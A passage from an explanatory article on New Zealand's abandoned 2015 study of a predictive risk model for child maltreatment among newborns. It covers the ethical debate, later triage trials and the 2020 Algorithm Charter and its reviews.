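Dare made this argument in the news outlet Stuff on 3 August 2015. A website later reprinted his article below a column by Crampton, in *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*. He called the comparison with lab rats "inflammatory and misleading". The study involved no untried treatment, removed no service and used data that agencies would have collected anyway. The New Zealand Initiative's *Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven* (2015), a think tank's defence of the study, took the same view and suggested that Tolley had simply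 misunderstood the proposal.

It is less clear whether she had. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, who interviewed her in 2021, write that she took the briefing to mean that officials would withhold services. But according to the ministry, she was concerned that officials would generate scores "in real time" and do nothing beyond the usual services. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) supports the ministry's account. It reports that officials had acknowledged in the briefing that information about a very high-risk child might sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it, and connects her "watch" comment to that passage. She may have held both the mistaken belief that officials would withhold services and the better-founded concern that they would do nothing extra.

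### Holding a high score without acting on it

The ministry would have held scores marking some babies as high risk and would have done nothing in response for most of those babies. Dare replied that the study posed no risk to them, since they would have been in the same position without it. This answers the charge that the study would make a child worse off, but not the charge that officials who learn of a serious risk then have a duty to act on it.

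Vaithianathan, who had led the work on the first model, made that charge herself. She told RNZ that she would have "great concerns" about waiting and watching. She said some of the babies would come to serious harm, and she did not know how officials could then explain having known of the risk since birth.

The strength of such a duty would depend partly on how well a score predicts maltreatment. In the ministry's test on past births, findings of maltreatment were far more common among the highest scorers than among other children, so the score was more than an unproven guess. But most of the highest scorers had no such finding, so referring them all would have brought mainly families with no recorded maltreatment to official attention.

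Whether the objection was sound also depends on what officials could have offered. If an effective service had been ready, withholding a referral for two years would have been very hard to justify. But the working group had doubts about the Children's Teams, and there is no obvious duty to refer a family to a service that may not help. That argument is weaker for a simple offer of support from a midwife or nurse, which might have done some good at little risk.

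The hardest cases would have been babies with very high scores whom no professional had identified. The study was designed partly to find these babies, because they would show what the model could add. But officials planned to wait two years before comparing the model's scores with the health boards' lists, and by then it would have been too late to help the babies in infancy.

The monitoring board partly addressed the objection, because it could have required action in some of these cases. However, the ministry did not say in its published answers how high a baby's risk had to be before the board would act. A high threshold would have left most of the flagged babies with only the usual services, while a low one would have led the board to intervene more often, and any abuse it prevented would have made the model look less accurate than it was.

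Other long-term studies have procedures for acting on what researchers learn. Susan Morton, who led Growing Up in New Zealand, a study of about 7,000 children, told RNZ that her team made sure key services were involved when a family seemed to be at risk. She thought the ministry could have designed an observational study without this one's apparent ethical problems. The comparison is imperfect because a score calculated from old records is weaker evidence than a family's present circumstances, but it suggests that researchers can observe families and still intervene.

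The New Zealand Initiative defended the study by pointing out that the government was also testing social bonds, a way of funding services that requires a comparison group whose members go without extra help. But in a social bond trial, other people receive the service, and researchers learn whether it works. The observational study would have tested only the prediction, so even an accurate prediction would not have shown that acting on a high score helped anyone.

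Officials could have avoided much of the difficulty by saving a copy of each baby's records soon after birth and calculating the scores two years later. They could still have measured the model's accuracy and compared its results with the health boards' lists, without anyone holding a score for a baby who might still need help. They would have lost some of the practical test of running the system live. A critic who thinks choosing not to calculate a risk is no better than ignoring it would also have to object to current practice, since the state already makes that choice about every child it does not score.

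Russell Wills, the Children's Commissioner, thought the proposal was well intended but told RNZ that "no ethics committee in New Zealand is going to wear that". He understood the plan as not intervening when risks were high, which blurs the difference between refusing normal services and offering nothing extra. He also worried that officials would rely on a score and ignore more recent information, such as a parent's progress in a programme. Dare accepted that a committee might have refused approval, perhaps over consent or bias in the records of abuse, but he objected to a minister settling the question in the margin of a briefing. Because the ministry withdrew the application, nobody knows what the committee would have decided.

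Vaithianathan did not side with Dare in the argument over the study. She doubted that following new babies would teach researchers much more than past records had. But the study's second aim was to find out whether the health boards' new schemes were already finding the same families, which past records could not show. She wanted agencies to start using the model and to examine closely whether it reduced abuse. In AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), published two months before the controversy, she complained that the country was "tinkering at the edges" and that "children are the losers".

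Her argument about the harm of delay counts against a two-year observational study as well as against Tolley's decision. It also assumes that earlier contact would have helped, which the working group did not yet know. A trial could have tested that assumption directly by offering voluntary support to some high-scoring families and comparing their outcomes with those of similar families, though services would have needed room for them.

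Tolley also objected to the use the study was meant to prepare for. She told the Herald that screening families outside the child protection system would "never fly", and described social workers with clipboards knocking on people's doors because of a predicted risk. The White Paper had proposed a gentler approach, in which someone the family already knew would offer support. But if the minister would not approve even that, there was little reason to score a whole year's babies to find out how well it might work.

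## Did the episode lead to the Algorithm Charter?

The Algorithm Charter is a set of voluntary commitments on the use of algorithms that New Zealand government agencies began signing in July 2020, five years after Tolley's decision became public. It covers several matters that had caused trouble for the newborn study, including secrecy, bias and the role of Māori. But officials did not name the child maltreatment model as a reason for the Charter in their main briefings on it. A 2018 dispute over Immigration New Zealand's modelling is a more likely prompt. Between Tolley's decision and the Charter, the ministry kept working on prediction in child protection, though only for children someone had already reported.

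### The triage test

In *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*, Rea and Erasmus (2017) tested whether a risk score could help social workers at CYF's National Contact Centre decide which reports of concern needed further assessment. People were reporting concerns about roughly 100,000 different children a year, and staff often had to decide quickly with incomplete information.

To judge past decisions, Rea and Erasmus counted a child as having a genuine concern if CYF intervened further or someone made another report within two years. By this measure, staff had made the right decision for about 60 per cent of the roughly 28,000 children reported in the first half of 2014. A logistic regression model built on benefit and child protection records would have been right for about 1,700 more children, an improvement of about six percentage points. However, this measure partly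 depends on CYF's own behaviour, as do the findings that the newborn model predicted. The model would also have referred more Māori children than staff did, and Rea and Erasmus did not know why.

They then tested the score with social workers, in a trial that Oranga Tamariki's *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers* (2018) dates to 2016. Participants worked through 12 composite case summaries with no identifying details, in which the concern was serious, possible or low. They made a decision on each case, saw a "Background Risk Indicator" and could then change their decision.

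The social workers changed about 15 per cent of their decisions after seeing the indicator, nearly always in the direction it suggested. Nobody downgraded a serious case because of a low score. But they responded slightly more to high scores than to low ones, so the tool might have increased referrals overall. Different social workers had reached different decisions on the same case before they saw the indicator, and Rea and Erasmus found no evidence that it reduced this variation. Aron Shlonsky, one of the academics who reviewed the newborn study, had expected a model to reduce individual bias. Because the cases were composites, nobody could check whether the changed decisions would have been better for a real child.

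Rea and Erasmus thought the results justified moving towards implementation. By then a new ministry, Oranga Tamariki, had replaced CYF. Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017) quotes officials who said in October of that year that they had made no decisions about using predictive risk modelling. A year later, according to Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), Oranga Tamariki was using no algorithms in its operational decisions. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin write that the reaction to Tolley's intervention "spelt the death" of the algorithm in New Zealand. That fits the newborn model, but the ministry ran its triage trial the year after the story broke.

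The government also kept using prediction elsewhere. Stats NZ describes an algorithm that the Ministry of Social Development used to rate school leavers' risk of long-term unemployment. One of its inputs was whether anyone had reported the young person to child protection. Service providers contacted the 40 per cent with the highest ratings and offered help with training and qualifications. Between 2012 and 2018 more than 60,000 young people accepted help from the service, a third of them after a referral based on the algorithm. A high rating therefore led to an offer of an existing service, whereas the newborn study included no such offer.

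Vaithianathan and three colleagues from the 2012 team, Jiang, Maloney and Putnam-Hornstein, developed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Ethical Analysis*, 2017). The county introduced it in August 2016 after two years of preparation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017). The tool supports staff who screen calls about possible maltreatment, so its purpose is closer to that of New Zealand's triage test than to that of the newborn model. Barmomanesh said in July 2025 that the county was still using it.

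### Boyle's and Tolley's later reflections

Bukowitz and O'Loughlin interviewed Tolley and Brendan Boyle, the ministry's former chief executive, in 2021. Both spoke about social licence, which is public acceptance of an organisation's actions, beyond its legal power to take them. Tolley doubted that the government had secured it even by the time her party left office. She also thought bureaucrats and academics had developed the model with "no real appreciation of what's happening on the ground". She said she could have named the ten families in her electorate who most concerned the ministry, and she expected solutions to come from communities.

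Her point about local knowledge is only partly an argument against the model. Its supporters hoped to find families whom nobody had yet noticed, and a politician who knows the ten best-known families in a district can say little about them. Her point is a stronger objection to acting on the scores, because acting on a score calculated in Wellington would still have required someone local whom the family trusted.

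Boyle mainly regretted how the ministry had introduced the model. He said "you can't just superimpose something cutting edge like this" on established practice, and that the professionals had to be brought along. He recalled that social workers were hard to engage when his team talked about a "background risk indicator", and more receptive when it talked about directing scarce services to the families who needed them. Rea and Erasmus found a warmer response. In their study, 87 per cent of participants were confident that they understood the indicator, but these social workers had just been trained in it. Some still wanted to see the factors behind a score, and a few thought the tool was too focused on risk and couldn't allow for cultural differences.

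Boyle also thought officials should have built up the minister's understanding gradually before asking for her support. He said public consultation was difficult to time because an agency needs to consult early but also needs something developed enough for people to comment on. By late 2014 the ministry had a detailed design, but the public had not yet had a say in it.

### How the Charter came about

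Officials began to set general rules for government data in May 2018, when the Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward published six principles for the safe and effective use of data and analytics. The Data Steward is based at Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. Under the principles, agencies should deliver clear public benefit, be transparent, understand the limits of their analysis, keep human oversight, use data fit for the purpose and remember the people behind the data.

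A few weeks earlier, a dispute had broken out over a model used by Immigration New Zealand. The model predicted, from past cases, the harm and cost likely to result if a person who had overstayed a visa remained in the country. In *Where did it algo wrong*, Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli reported that the immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, put the tool on hold amid claims of ethnic profiling. They argued that it was time for proper oversight, as more examples of predictive analytics in government were coming to light.

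On 7 May 2018 the ministers for statistics, digital services, justice and social development met to discuss a common approach to data, including the growing use of algorithms. A week later officials recommended a stocktake. Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018) explains that many agencies used algorithms to support decisions but nobody kept a central record of them. When ministers announced the project later that month, Clare Curran, the digital services minister, linked it to interest in artificial intelligence and to new privacy laws in New Zealand and Europe, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake*.

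Fourteen agencies described their own algorithms for the stocktake, which Stats NZ published in October 2018. It found that people still made almost all significant decisions, but that agencies could explain their algorithms more clearly and share good practice. It also recommended bringing a Māori perspective into the development of algorithms. The stocktake concentrated on algorithms in use, so agencies could easily leave out a shelved model. The four examples Immigration New Zealand gave in Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment agency submissions* (2018) covered identity checks, visa applications and air passengers, and did not include the overstayer model.

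In June 2019 officials gave ministers four options. Agencies could respond to the stocktake separately, follow a compulsory action plan, sign a voluntary charter or invest in training for analysts. Stats NZ's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019) shows that the compulsory plan scored higher than the charter on the officials' own criteria. Officials recommended the charter and training anyway, because agencies were reluctant to accept compulsion. They supported an independent regulator in principle but wanted more experience first. They also acknowledged that people might think a voluntary charter had too little impact, and that agencies might apply it unevenly.

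Officials then consulted 28 agencies and revised the draft. Stats NZ's *Responding to feedback on the Algorithm Charter* (2019) contains the September version, which was modelled on an earlier charter about making public information accessible to disabled people. Public consultation followed at the end of the year. Agencies wanted the Charter to cover only algorithms with a significant effect on people, while many public submitters wanted it to cover all data-driven decisions, according to Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter*. The narrower scope would have covered one to six algorithms per agency. The final text used a risk rating instead of a fixed boundary. James Shaw, the statistics minister, launched the Charter in July 2020 and called it a world first.

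### Evidence of influence

None of the May 2018 briefing, the September 2019 briefing and the Charter mentions the child maltreatment model. In the June 2019 paper, officials placed their work in the context of overseas debates about algorithms, commitments to open government and the Christchurch Call, an international agreement on online extremism that followed the mosque attacks that March. These documents do not show that the newborn study led to the Charter.

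The available documents do not rule out a link between the episode and the charter either. Officials released the 2018 briefing with parts withheld, and briefings rarely record everything ministers are considering. Jacinda Ardern, who had attacked the newborn study in opposition, was prime minister by 2018. But her knowledge of the episode is not evidence that it shaped a policy two other ministers commissioned three years after the story broke.

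The evidence that the immigration dispute led to the charter is stronger, though also circumstantial. The May 2018 briefing does not mention the dispute, but ministers met only weeks after Lees-Galloway paused the overstayer model, and outside experts were already calling for oversight of government algorithms in general.

If the newborn study did influence the Charter, it most plausibly did so through the Ministry of Social Development, which had proposed the study. By 2018 the ministry was developing a Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework for its own use of data, and other agencies were trying it out. The Charter lists this framework among its foundations. The ministry's staff may well have drawn on what happened in 2015, but none of the Charter papers attributes the framework to those events. The previous government's social investment policy had also raised wider questions about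 personal data, partly through a proposal that non-governmental organisations hand over information about individual clients.

Bukowitz and O'Loughlin do not connect the episode to the Charter either, although their case study appeared two years after the Charter's launch and discusses social licence at length. When they describe what followed Tolley's intervention, they mention multi-agency teams of officials but not the Charter.

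The Charter's resemblance to the criticisms of the newborn study is weak evidence that the dispute led to it, because other governments adopted similar principles without such a dispute. Taylor Fry's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), a consultancy's assessment for the government, compares the Charter with Australian and British frameworks that also call for transparency, fairness and accountability. The commitment to Māori is more distinctive, but it rests on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, which officials invoke in many areas of policy.

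### The Charter applied to the stopped study

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) calls for each agency to rate its own algorithms by estimating how likely an unintended harm is and how serious or widespread it would be. The agency "must" apply the Charter if the resulting risk is high, "should" if it is moderate, and "could" if it is low.

If the newborn model had been put into use, it would have deserved a high risk rating, because it would have scored nearly every baby in the country and most of the families it flagged would have been false positives. It is less clear whether the Charter would have covered the observational study, because signatories promise to assess the impact of "decisions informed by our algorithms", and officials did not intend to use most of the scores to make decisions. The ministry could have called the study research and rated its risk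 as low. The lack of any planned response to most high scores would then have been a reason not to apply the Charter, even though it was also the best argument against the study.

If the ministry had given the study a high risk rating, the transparency commitment would have required it to explain the model clearly, perhaps in a plain-English document. That would have been hard to reconcile with asking the ethics committee to consider the application in secret. Signatories also promise to consult the people their algorithms affect, so the ministry would have needed to speak to parents' groups and others before starting. But the Charter doesn't require each parent's consent, so officials could still have scored a baby without the family's agreement.

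The partnership commitment requires agencies to embed a te ao Māori perspective, or Māori worldview, in developing and using algorithms. The ministry had commissioned Māori reviewers, but they commented on a project that others had designed. Taylor Fry advises agencies to involve Māori from the beginning. However, the Charter does not address Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should have authority over data about Māori. It would not have settled who had the right to decide whether the ministry could use those families' records in this way.

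The ministry had already done much of what signatories to the Charter commit to on bias and peer review. But the Charter doesn't limit the size of gaps in error rates, so an agency could identify a disparity, explain how it was managing it and keep using the algorithm.

The charter's commitment to human oversight would have required naming a contact for public questions, explaining what people did with the scores and giving families a way to challenge decisions. Families in the observational study would have had little to appeal, because a high score usually led to no decision. To appeal, parents would also have needed to know that their baby had a score.

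The Charter does not resolve the main ethical question of whether officials may hold a high risk score for a baby without offering extra help. Nor does it require an agency to show that an effective service exists before predicting who needs it. The 2018 principles came closer to such a requirement because they called for agencies to demonstrate a public benefit. In the Charter, the words "clear public benefit" appear only in the commitment to the Treaty.

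Ministers and officials would still have made these choices under the charter. Agencies sign it voluntarily, rate their own risk and face no penalty for breaking their commitments. By contrast, the ethics committee could have refused to approve the study, though it never considered it.

### The Charter since 2020

Taylor Fry's consultants interviewed 25 agencies and experts for the first-year review, though their terms of reference excluded the Charter's wording and voluntary status. They found almost universal support for the Charter. By December 2021 it had 27 signatories, including more than half of government departments. Many signatories had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, and a few had published the results. The Ministry of Justice, for example, published an online list of its algorithms with the purpose and risk rating of each.

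Most agencies had not yet reached the harder commitments, such as measuring and managing bias. They were unsure what counted as an algorithm and where to find Māori data experts, who were few and in heavy demand. Some worried that an agency could manipulate its own risk rating, and some thought one agency had rated an important algorithm too low. One sophisticated user of algorithms had declined to sign because it feared the cost of complying.

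The review also found no clear oversight body. Someone with a privacy complaint could go to the Privacy Commissioner, but there was no equivalent for a person affected by an algorithm. The consultants suggested a public register, a more detailed risk assessment and perhaps non-binding audits. *Review of Government Use of Algorithms*, an assessment for the international Open Government Partnership, rated the ambition of New Zealand's wider commitment on algorithms as low and its early results as marginal.

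In 2023, Stats NZ issued an algorithm impact assessment guide in response to the request for better risk assessment. The guide helps agencies examine a project in more detail than the Charter's small matrix does, but it does not make the Charter enforceable. The Charter has changed little. In June 2026, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* listed 29 signatories, including the Ministry of Social Development and Oranga Tamariki. The page gave its last review date as June 2023 and still described Stats NZ as beginning work on the findings of the 2021 review.

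Public servants now have newer guidance alongside the Charter, including a 2025 Public Service AI Framework and advice on generative AI. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, by johnielb, compares New Zealand unfavourably with Canada, which has reviewed its directive on automated decisions four times. Canada also clearly separates its advice on generative AI from its rules on other algorithms, while New Zealand does not. The distinction matters for child protection because a regression model that ranks families by risk raises different problems from a chatbot that drafts a letter.

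The idea of using such a model has returned to public debate. In March 2026 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026). Social workers are under more strain than ever, and the article discusses what New Zealand might gain from using predictive tools more actively and what the dangers would be. If Oranga Tamariki took up the idea, the Charter would guide it, but the agency would itself decide how strictly the Charter applied.
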